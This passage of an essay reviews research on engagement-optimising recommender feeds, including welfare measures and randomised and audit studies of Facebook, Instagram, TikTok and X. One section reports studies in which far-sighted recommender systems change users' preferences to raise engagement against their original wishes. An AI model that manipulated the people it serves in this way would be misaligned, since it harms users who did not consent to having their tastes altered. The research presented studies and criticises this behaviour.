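A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a small reward for a step on the way to a goal. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward, M, but the agent then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Staying at the intermediate step earns an average proxy reward of M/20, more than the agent would average by going on to the goal. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore never leaves the intermediate step, although its true reward there is −1 at every moment. A feed that rewards replies because they sometimes lead to friendships could make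 a similar mistake by promoting endless arguments between strangers. The paper's example depends on the goal being slow to repeat, because staying at the intermediate step would be less attractive if the agent could reach the goal often.

### Items that look better than they are

A platform could account for everything users care about, estimate it without bias, and still overestimate the value of the items it shows, because choosing the items with the highest estimates favours those whose estimates are too high by chance. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

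Suppose 1,000 videos have true values that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the errors in the estimates follow the same distribution. The highest estimate will be about 4.6 on average. The video it belongs to will have a true value of only about 2.3, because the expected true value of any item is

estimate × (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

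and here the fraction is one half. The best video in the pool is worth about 3.2 on average, so the user misses out on something, but a video picked at random is worth 0. With errors of this kind, the order of the estimates is still the best order available.

The ranking itself goes wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. Say a well-known creator's new video has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and a newcomer's has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4. Multiplying the estimates by their fractions, 0.8 and 0.2, gives expected true values of 1.6 and 0.6. A system that sorts by the raw estimates therefore puts the newcomer's video first, even though its expected value is lower. The system can correct for this by sorting on the multiplied estimates instead, provided the error variance of each is known. Very large errors are harder to correct for, for the reasons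 El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave.

The same thing happens when a company chooses between versions of its feed. If engineers test 100 changes that do nothing, and each result has a standard error of 0.5%, the change with the best result will appear to raise the metric by about 1.25%. Replacing engagement with a survey measure would not remove this effect and could make it worse, because a platform has far fewer survey answers than clicks, and estimates based on less data have larger errors.

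### Feeds that change their users' tastes

So far we have assumed that what users want stays the same. But a system that maximises engagement over weeks or months can also raise it by changing what users want, if some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first scores −100 because Bob judges it by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 because he judges it by his new ones. The total is zero after two and positive after three. A system that plans only one step ahead leaves Bob alone, but one that plans three or more steps ahead converts him, even though the original Bob would have objected.

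They prove a general version for cases where a user can switch once, permanently, from one set of preferences to another. If the system can achieve a higher average score after the switch than the best average it could achieve without it, then over a long enough period every optimal strategy influences the user's preferences. The theorem requires each score to reflect what the user wants at that moment. Engagement data fits that description because clicks reflect the user's current preferences, even after those preferences have changed.

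Shortening a recommender's planning horizon isn't a general solution. A system that optimises only for the next click will favour clickbait, which earns a click now but makes people trust the feed less later. A system with a longer horizon will avoid it, which Carroll and colleagues note was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon helps when the harm shows up in the user's later behaviour, but it makes things worse when the harm is that the user comes to want the wrong things.

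An earlier simulation, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), illustrates how far the measures can diverge. The simulated users' choices were more predictable in some regions of taste than in others, which made those regions more profitable for the recommender. The paper compared a short-sighted recommender with one that used reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error, to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. The reinforcement-learning recommender achieved more engagement (7.49 against 5.71), but the items it chose scored lower when judged by users' original preferences (−0.08 against 1.99) and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed (−1.09 against 2.01).

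When the researchers also rewarded the far-sighted system for scoring well on those two other standards, its engagement fell to 5.28 and its score by users' original preferences rose to 6.21. These results come from a simulation that the researchers designed so that the incentive to change users would take effect. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

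Engagement remains a reasonable guide to welfare to the extent that users' tastes are stable over the period the system plans for. It can also be one when tastes change, if the user would welcome the change. Someone who has learned to love opera through a music app doesn't want the app to go back to what they liked at first. But it is difficult to decide which changes are improvements. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways of scoring a system whose users' preferences can change. They find that each either permits influence users may not want or makes the system so cautious that it can do little or nothing.

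### Creators who adapt to the metric

The models above take the supply of content as given, but creators respond to what the feed rewards, as YouTube's uploaders did with their thumbnails. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a competition in which each creator chooses how much effort to put into quality and how much into gaming tricks, such as sensational wording. Both raise engagement, and tricks do so with less effort, but they make the content worse for the user, who leaves if its total benefit is negative.

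In their simplest example, with one kind of user, the quantities are:

engagement = quality + tricks

user's benefit = quality − tricks/t + b

creator's cost = quality + c × tricks

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, b is the benefit of a piece of content made with no special effort, and c, which is less than 1, is the cost of tricks relative to quality.

Suppose tricks take no effort (c = 0), t = 1 and b = 1. A creator with quality 2 can add tricks up to a level of 3 before the user leaves. Anyone who uses fewer loses to a rival who uses more, so competition pushes every creator to the limit, where the user's benefit is zero. If the platform instead recommended content at random, creators would have no reason to improve quality or add tricks. Their content would be mediocre, but the user would get a benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that with identical users and a positive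 b, engagement-based ranking always leaves users worse off than random recommendations, after creators have adjusted in both cases.

This ends the same way as the moreishness example in the Kleinberg model, where the longest sessions left the user with nothing. Immorlica and colleagues show that the two models can be combined by treating lasting interest as quality and moreishness as tricks. Creators then choose p themselves, so a feed can become more moreish without anyone at the platform changing the ranking formula.

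The best content also tends to contain the most tricks, because a creator who uses more tricks has to offer more quality to keep users from leaving. Immorlica and colleagues checked this against the survey that Milli and colleagues ran on Twitter, measuring tricks by the author's anger and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This gives the theory little support, because likes are themselves a form of engagement. If angry posts attract more likes, the correlation would appear even if those posts were no better.

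When users are identical, the average quality of what they consume falls as tricks take more effort to produce, because creators have to put more of their effort into tricks to stay competitive. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing the ranking metric, as Twitter did, may improve quality, since creators would no longer waste effort working out how to game it. Higher quality wouldn't necessarily make users better off, though. In the example where tricks take no effort, average quality is as high as it would be if the platform ranked by quality directly, but the tricks cancel out the benefit to users.

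The result about random recommendations doesn't hold for every audience. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two kinds of user, whose tolerance for tricks differs but not by too much, in which engagement-based ranking leaves users better off than random recommendations. When the two kinds differ enough, random recommendations can again be better for users. If users are identical and content made with no special effort isn't worth their time (b is zero or negative), users get zero benefit under both methods. Immorlica and colleagues also assume that users can judge an item before consuming it and that creators have fully adapted. Engagement is likely to be a better guide to user welfare soon after a platform adopts a new metric than it is later, when creators have worked out how to exploit it.

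Ranking content by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking it by quality would. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case where this happens because there are many sufficiently different kinds of user, so each creator aims at a small group and has little reason to invest in quality. It can't happen when all users are identical. A platform that cared only about engagement might therefore still want to rank by quality, but it would first need a way to measure quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest asking users for occasional feedback.

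## Choosing a measure of user welfare

A platform that asks its users for feedback first has to choose a question. It could ask whether they liked a video, whether they were glad they had spent the evening on the app, or whether they would rather the app didn't exist. The same person could like the video but regret the evening and wish the app didn't exist.

A claim of harm also needs a comparison. Uğurel and Yabe define the regret of following a recommendation as the value of the best available alternative minus the value of what the user got. Suppose an evening of videos has a net value of 6 to someone, and an early night has a value of 7. The person benefited from the videos, but the regret is 1. An assessor who asks only whether users benefited from the app will miss that loss, but one who compares every evening with the best possible evening will find harm almost everywhere.

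### Asking about posts and sessions

Questions about single items are the easiest to use. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users whether they wanted to see more tweets like a given one. This question takes seconds to answer and lets researchers compare two rankings post by post. The answers can identify posts that people react to but don't want, such as an insult they can't resist replying to. Some platforms also use survey answers to rank posts.

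Surveys about individual items miss anything that builds up over a session. Someone might want more clips like each of the forty they watched and still regret watching them all. The results also depend on who answers, since people who respond to a pop-up question may differ from people who dismiss it.

Regret in the everyday sense of being sorry afterwards covers the whole session, so it suits the worry that people stay too long. Ahmed and colleagues found that it rose with the gap between intended and actual time. But that gap is a risky target, because a user who loses two hours every night may start to plan for two hours, which closes the gap without improving anything. People who never think about what else they could have done can also lose out without feeling regret.

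### Retention and the case for engagement

Long-term retention, meaning whether people still use or pay for a service months later, can be measured without a survey. It is a fairly persuasive measure for a subscription service, because unhappy customers can save money by leaving. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Netflix optimises for plays and thumbs-up ratings as proxies for retention. Research at Netflix provides some of the better evidence that engagement can track what users want.

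In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modelled the daily choices of two million US Netflix subscribers among about 7,000 titles. They estimated that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. To check the model, they ran an experiment that changed which categories of title people saw. The model's predictions of what viewers would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with their actual choices.

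They also asked why people who receive a recommendation are more likely to watch the title than an average user who doesn't. Existing taste accounted for 51.3% of the difference. Another 41.9% came from targeting, because Netflix recommends titles to the people whose choices a recommendation changes most. Only 6.8% came from exposure, the effect that showing a title would have on anyone. If exposure had explained most of the difference, viewing figures would mainly have reflected what Netflix put on the screen. However, a system that was good at finding people who can't resist a particular show would also score highly on targeting.

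Aridor and colleagues had experimental evidence from a test on about 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix froze the recommender for some of them and kept improving it for others. Those with the improved version watched 0.37% more hours, played 1.2% more distinct titles and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. The number of titles they watched for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter) was 1.3% higher. The difference in titles was larger than the difference in hours, so longer binges alone can't explain the result.

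Viewers liked the average title no better, though. The share of plays that lasted half an hour fell slightly, as did the share of ratings that were thumbs-up. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to play extra titles that suited them less well, which would lower the average even if nobody's first choice got worse. A viewer who goes from liking six of ten titles to liking seven of twelve has found one more good title, but the share they like has dropped from 60% to 58%. Whether the two extra titles were a gain depends on what the viewer would otherwise have done, which Netflix's logs don't record.

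Zielnicki and colleagues expect higher retention to reflect greater consumer welfare, but they make no precise claims about the value to users because the implications would depend on the mechanism. Their position seems right, and the caution matters more for social media. Netflix subscribers can cancel without losing touch with anyone, but people may keep returning to a social platform because their friends are there.

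### Well-being scales

Another approach is to ask people how they feel, take the platform away from some of them at random, and ask again. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations on an overall index. The people who left also knew less about the news afterwards, which a well-being scale would not measure.

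*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger version, run before the 2020 US presidential election with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. It involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Both groups therefore went through a deactivation, which made people less likely to report feeling better just because they had taken part in one.

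Afterwards, participants rated how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". An index of the three answers improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook improvement would move someone from the median to just above the 52nd percentile. By comparison, the average psychological intervention in one review had an effect of 0.27. The Instagram result was significant by itself (p = 0.016) but not after a correction for the 61 outcomes in the wider study (p = 0.14).

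When people left Instagram, they spent all of the freed time on other smartphone apps, and Facebook users did so with most of theirs. The experiment therefore measured whether Instagram is worse than the other things people do on their phones, not whether social media is worse than life away from a screen. It also included only people willing to leave for $25 a week, and each left while most of their friends stayed.

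Effects this small make it hard to test a change in ranking. As a rule of thumb, a simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 16/d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. For an effect of 0.06, that is roughly 4,400 people per group. If a change to the feed had a tenth of the effect of removing Facebook, the test would need about 440,000 survey responses per group. Baseline surveys reduce the number, but only a platform could easily run a test that large.

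Correlations are easier to obtain than experimental results. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* found that use of platforms built on algorithmic feeds tends to go with lower well-being, and use of platforms designed for social connection with higher well-being. This pattern is consistent with the worry that ranking harms users, but it may also arise because lonely or anxious people choose different apps. When Allcott and colleagues (2025) applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from those of their experiment in unpredictable directions.

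### The payment users would need

Economists often measure the value of a free service by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up. To get honest answers, researchers tell participants that a computer will draw an offer at random. Anyone whose stated price is below the offer gives up the service and receives the amount offered, while everyone else keeps the service and gets no money. Participants therefore do best by stating the lowest amount they would accept. Someone who needs $50 but says $80 would miss an acceptable offer of $65, and if they said $30, they might have to give up the service for $40.

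*Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) used methods of this kind with 19,923 US users of four platforms. On average, users valued a month's access to Facebook at $101, Instagram at $91, LinkedIn at $87 and X at $78. The paper estimates that each platform generates between $53 billion and $215 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value that users get beyond what they pay.

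A payment measure can include everything the user cares about, including news, jobs and family photos, and it gives an answer in money, as measures of trading costs do. But it can seem to conflict with measures of happiness. The Wellbeing Research Centre observes that participants in the four-week Facebook deactivation experiment were happier during their month without it, yet still wanted a significant sum to stay off for another. They may have valued things that a mood scale leaves out. Habit may also have raised the sums they asked for, since these fell after the month away. Participants may also have wanted to avoid being the only ones missing from Facebook.

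### One service with two values

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested that possibility with US college students. Write u(own use, others' use) for how well off a student is, where own use is 1 or 0 and X is the share of other people who use the platform. For a free service, there are two ways to work out what a user gets from it:

individual surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

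market surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

Individual surplus measures how much better off a user is on the platform than if they alone left. It is the standard measure, and Aral and colleagues used it. Market surplus measures how much better off a user is than if nobody used the platform. The two are equal if non-users don't care how many others are on the platform. If being left out hurts, individual surplus is higher, and it can be positive when market surplus is negative. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which each user gains by staying while others do, but would be better off if the platform didn't exist.

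The researchers asked each student user to value a four-week break from the platform in three ways. They first asked what payment the student would need to deactivate alone, and then what payment the student would need if all other participating students at the same university had also been asked to deactivate for money. Finally, students chose between keeping things as they were and having every participating student deactivate, themselves included. Those who wanted everyone off said how much money they would give up to make it happen. The table gives the averages for current users, with a minus sign where they would pay to be rid of the platform.

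| Valuation of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Leaving when others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share of users with a negative value when everyone leaves | 60% | 46% |

TikTok is therefore worth $55 to its average user by one measure and −$24 by the other. The $79 difference is the implied cost of being left out while everyone else stays, and for Instagram that cost is $53. Students who didn't use the platforms gave similar answers. They would pay an average of $65 to have others leave TikTok and $39 to have others leave Instagram, though the $39 average comes from only 25 people.

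The middle row shows that users still wanted $39 to give up TikTok even when others had been asked to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some may enjoy being among the few who still have access. If so, getting everyone to leave at once wouldn't be enough, because individuals would be tempted to go back.

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether students just disliked technology companies. The apps' value was lower when everyone gave them up than when one person did, but it remained large and positive. The researchers also asked users who wished the platform didn't exist why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40% of these users on TikTok and 76% on Instagram.

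There are reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably value the platforms more. Among the Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The mass deactivation also never took place, because it required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up. But participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of its going ahead at 45% on average, so they had some reason to take the question seriously.

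The Instagram result is also much weaker than the TikTok result. The average is negative, but the median user valued keeping Instagram at $10, and fewer than half would pay to have everyone leave. When Bursztyn and colleagues (2026) include non-users, the averages fall to −$43 for TikTok and −$9 for Instagram. The TikTok figure depends on the share of non-users, who made up nearly half of the final sample but only about a third of those who started the survey. If they made up a third of the sample, the average would be about −$38.

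The platforms rank in the opposite order on a simpler question. Asked whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. This question was about the whole world forever, rather than four weeks on one campus, and no money depended on this answer. An assessor can conclude that many students are in a trap, but not which platform is worse.

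All of these valuations also concern the whole platform, so the $24 is not an estimate of the harm done by TikTok's ranking. A student might wish that Instagram didn't exist because of the parties they see there, for example, but they would see those parties whatever order the posts appeared in.

### Limits that users set themselves

Even someone with perfect self-control can fall into the trap. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, studied how much use comes from a lack of self-control. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override a limit on the spot.

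Limits were optional, but 78% of the people with the tool set limits that restricted their use and kept them in place into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests they didn't expect to stop when they wanted to without it.

The researchers paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during that period. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using social media less now therefore leads to less use later, as one would expect if it is habit-forming. This also means that retention partly reflects how much people used an app in the past.

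Allcott and colleagues (2021) combined the two results in a model. Results from the tool alone suggest that self-control problems add 22 minutes a day, but each day's extra use also strengthens the habit. Including this effect raises the estimate to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. It depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade, but most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave a larger effect.

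A third of use is overuse, but the estimated loss is only $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 28 cents for each hour of overuse. The loss is small because people would almost have chosen many of those minutes anyway, and the first minute past the ideal stopping point reduces welfare very little. Allcott and colleagues (2026) scale the loss up to $20.3 billion a year for the United States, and stress that people can overuse a product and still gain a lot from it. Other estimates of the surplus from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

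Participants also differed widely from the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An assessor concerned about severe harm should look for that 13%, who could easily be missed if the average loss is small.

Self-set limits also miss some problems. They measure how much people want to use an app but not what they want to see on it, so someone who wants a kinder feed for the same hour a day would set no limit. People who don't know they have a problem wouldn't set one either, though lack of awareness seems to have been a modest problem in this experiment, since the control group underestimated its future use by only about 4%. The surveys also helped participants choose limits that matched their ideal use. Short-form video has grown a lot since 2020, so the 31% may be out of date.

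### Does considered judgement deserve priority?

Most of these measures assume that what people think on reflection counts for more than what they do. A sceptic could reply that reflection is also behaviour, and takes less effort than acting on it. It is easy to tell a researcher that one should spend less time on TikTok, especially when newspapers keep saying so. Someone who sets a limit in the morning may be tired and want to be entertained at eleven at night, and it isn't obvious why the morning preference should take priority.

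The point about cheap talk is a fair criticism of surveys, but much of the evidence above is about what people did. They gave up money to keep the time-limit tool and went on using it for weeks, including on evenings when they presumably wanted to watch more. They also reported that their screen time was closer to their ideal. If behaviour reveals preferences, then setting a limit reveals one, and so does scrolling until the limit cuts in. Behaviour alone can't settle which of the two to count, so someone has to decide, and the user's own view after trying both seems a better basis than the platform's.

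The collective trap doesn't depend on this argument. A student who stays on TikTok because everyone else is there can want the same thing morning and night. Their behaviour correctly shows that they prefer staying to being the only one to leave, but it can't show whether they would rather TikTok didn't exist, because nobody has offered them that choice.

Many users' behaviour largely matches their considered judgement about how much time to spend. In the 2020 survey for *Digital Addiction*, about 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and most said that their phones made their lives better. Overriding these users' choices would need some other justification. Considered judgement can also be wrong, or can change with what the feed has shown someone. It is the best available standard for disputes about what users want, but an assessor should be more confident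 of harm when surveys, payments and self-set limits all indicate it.

### Matching the measure to the question

No single measure of user welfare suits every purpose, and some results differ because the measures capture different things. A team choosing between two rankings has little use for an estimate of how people would fare if Instagram didn't exist, and a legislator considering a ban shouldn't rely on thumbs-up ratings.

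| Question | Most suitable measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two rankings shows people more of what they want? | Item surveys | Time lost over a whole session |
| Which sessions do people wish had gone differently? | Regret, with intended and actual time | Losses that users don't notice or have come to expect |
| Does a paid service satisfy its customers over time? | Long-term retention | Habit, and what customers would otherwise do |
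| Does using a platform change how people feel? | Well-being scales in a randomised experiment | Small effects, and benefits other than mood |
| What would one person lose by leaving alone? | Payment to give up the service | Self-control problems, and whether users wish the platform didn't exist |
| Are people better off because the platform exists? | Payment for or against everyone leaving | Effects beyond the group asked, and the part due to ranking |
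| How much use goes beyond what people would choose in advance? | Self-set limits | Poor content, and users unaware of a problem |

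## Testing whether the ranking causes harm

Even with a good measure of welfare, it is hard to show that the ranking caused a loss. A feed full of angry posts may result from the ranking or from the accounts the user chose to follow. Researchers use five main designs to separate these two causes.

### What each design can attribute

The weakest design uses test accounts, also called sock puppets. A program poses as a user, and the auditor records what the platform shows it. If two accounts differ only in that one lingers on diet videos, a consistent difference between their feeds must come from the platform's response to the lingering. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) warns that such accounts are at best a proxy for real people. They can show that recommendations can lead a user to extreme videos, but not how many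 people get there that way. Milli and colleagues note that later studies found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although researchers had once suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step.

Users can donate data by reporting what they see or by installing a browser extension that records it. These data show what real users' feeds contain, but not why. If 30% of the posts in someone's feed are angry and they follow a lot of angry commentators, an auditor can't tell how much of the 30% is due to the ranking.

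A side-by-side audit collects two feeds for the same person at the same moment, the platform's own and a reverse-chronological one. The person follows the same accounts in both, so any difference in content must come from the ranking. However, the audit can't show how using either feed for weeks would affect the person.

To test whether the ranking causes harm, researchers need an experiment. They can write a browser extension that reorders, hides or adds posts on the live page, and switch it on for a random selection of volunteers. Like an A/B test, this shows the effect of a change, but the researchers' change may be quite unlike anything the platform does. The method also works only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

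Platforms can run the strongest kind of experiment because they can change any part of the ranking, including on phones, for very large random groups. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes collaborations with outsiders on such experiments as rare and highly selective, and notes that platforms seldom disclose the experiments they run for themselves.

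### Twitter's two feeds in 2023

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's engagement-based feed by comparing it with a chronological one for 806 US users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based feed would have shown each person and hid them behind an overlay so that the person couldn't read them early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shuffled together.

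The table gives the main differences, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the engagement-based feed scored higher than the chronological one. Out-group animosity is hostility towards people on the other political side.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | 0.12 | – |
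| Out-group animosity in the tweet | – | 0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see more tweets like it | 0.06 | −0.18 |

If anger scores followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would put the average tweet in the engagement-based feed at about the 68th percentile of the chronological feed. Readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test for retention and contented people come back.

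The last row matters most for user welfare, and its results are mixed. The ranking chose political tweets that users wanted less than the ones they would have seen without it. But users rated the engagement-based feed slightly higher overall, so the audit doesn't show that ranking made Twitter worse for them.

The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preference. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1, according to whether the user wanted more like it, and kept the top ten of about twenty. This feed was bound to do well on stated preference, since they built it from those answers, but it also contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and animosity than the engagement-based feed. The improvement came mostly from removing tweets by people on the other political side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

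People may like hearing their opponents criticised, in which case asking them what they want won't produce a more civil feed. But when the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity, hostile content fell sharply and users didn't see more tweets from their own side. Half of the tweets in the pool were there because they were engaging, whereas a platform could search thousands of candidates for civil posts from the other side.

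The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They also had to consider every tweet, whereas most people scroll past many. Their own politics may have influenced their judgements of the tweets' authors, but the language model GPT-4 gave broadly similar ratings. The results describe the ranking system of early 2023, which X has since replaced, so they aren't evidence about its current feed.

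### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to test whether a feed changes people's attitudes (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). They moved a random group of consenting users from the default feeds to reverse-chronological ones. The samples were about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a news release from the lead author's department, Princeton SPIA.

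People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Yet over three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on the issues, or in affective polarisation, the dislike that supporters of one party feel for the other. The trial was large enough to detect an effect on affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations, so any effect on it among these people was probably very small.

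A companion trial removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. These users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less. As in the other trial, their attitudes didn't change, but they knew less about the news. According to Princeton SPIA's release, this is because more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

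However, the default feed, which served as the control, changed partway through the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the default feed than in the chronological one. In separate data on news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by about 24% in an overlapping period, and they argue that the emergency changes may explain much of the difference between the two feeds.

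The two measures of untrustworthiness differ, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. According to Courthouse News, the study's independent observer told the journal Science that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much. The finding on attitudes still stands as a comparison between a chronological feed and the feed Facebook was running that autumn, but it is weaker evidence about the feed Facebook runs outside election periods.

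### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who had probably used it for years. If a feed changes people mainly when they first use it, removing it later might have no visible effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off, without X's help. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users to one or the other and paid them to stay with it for about seven weeks.

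About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed. Those who switched to the chronological feed showed no significant change in political attitudes, which matches the result from Facebook and Instagram. The other quarter had been using the chronological feed. Compared with those who stayed on it, those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 20% of those who stayed. Switching in either direction had no significant effect on affective polarisation, party loyalty or well-being.

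Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and conservatives, and 58% fewer from news organisations, than the chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithm started following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in their feeds after they turned it off. By the end of the study, conservative accounts made up a 60% larger share of their chronological feeds than of the feeds of people who had never switched.

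Side-by-side audits are therefore likely to miss part of the algorithm's influence. They treat the chronological feed as what users would see without the algorithm, but the algorithm has already affected whom users follow. Milli and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their own audit.

In the X experiment, people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were older, better educated and heavier users than the other group. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may react to it differently for reasons that no survey recorded. This group was also small, at only about 1,200 people.

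The experiment is good evidence that the ranking influenced people without their asking for it, but a change of opinion isn't necessarily a harm. Someone whose views on immigration have moved to the right may be glad of it, as may someone whose views have moved to the left on another platform. Whether the ranking left people worse off depends on whether they would endorse the change, the same difficulty Carroll and colleagues found with changing preferences.

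### Reordering live feeds

Swapping a whole algorithm for a chronological feed changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one thing in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which Science published in 2025. They used a language model to find political posts on X that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party and support for political violence or undemocratic practices. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

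The trial involved 1,256 people and ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes to their feeds for the first three. In one experiment, a browser extension moved the hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91%. In the other, it added more of them, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder.

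The two opposite results are more convincing together than either is alone, because both confidence intervals came close to zero (the first ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees). Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Hostile posts also affected people's mood while they were scrolling. Removing these posts lowered anger by 5 points and sadness by 4 on a 100-point scale shown in the feed, and adding them had roughly the opposite effect. When Piccardi and colleagues later surveyed participants about their emotions over the whole week, they found no significant difference.

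Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer trial. They held a competition for ranking methods that might benefit society, chose three entries and added two methods of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, an extension applied one of the five methods, or none, to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people. Two methods moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts likely to appeal to both sides. The fifth added news from reliable outlets.

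Taken together, the five methods reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees. Only two of the methods had clear effects individually: adding news, and moving constructive posts up while moving toxic ones down.

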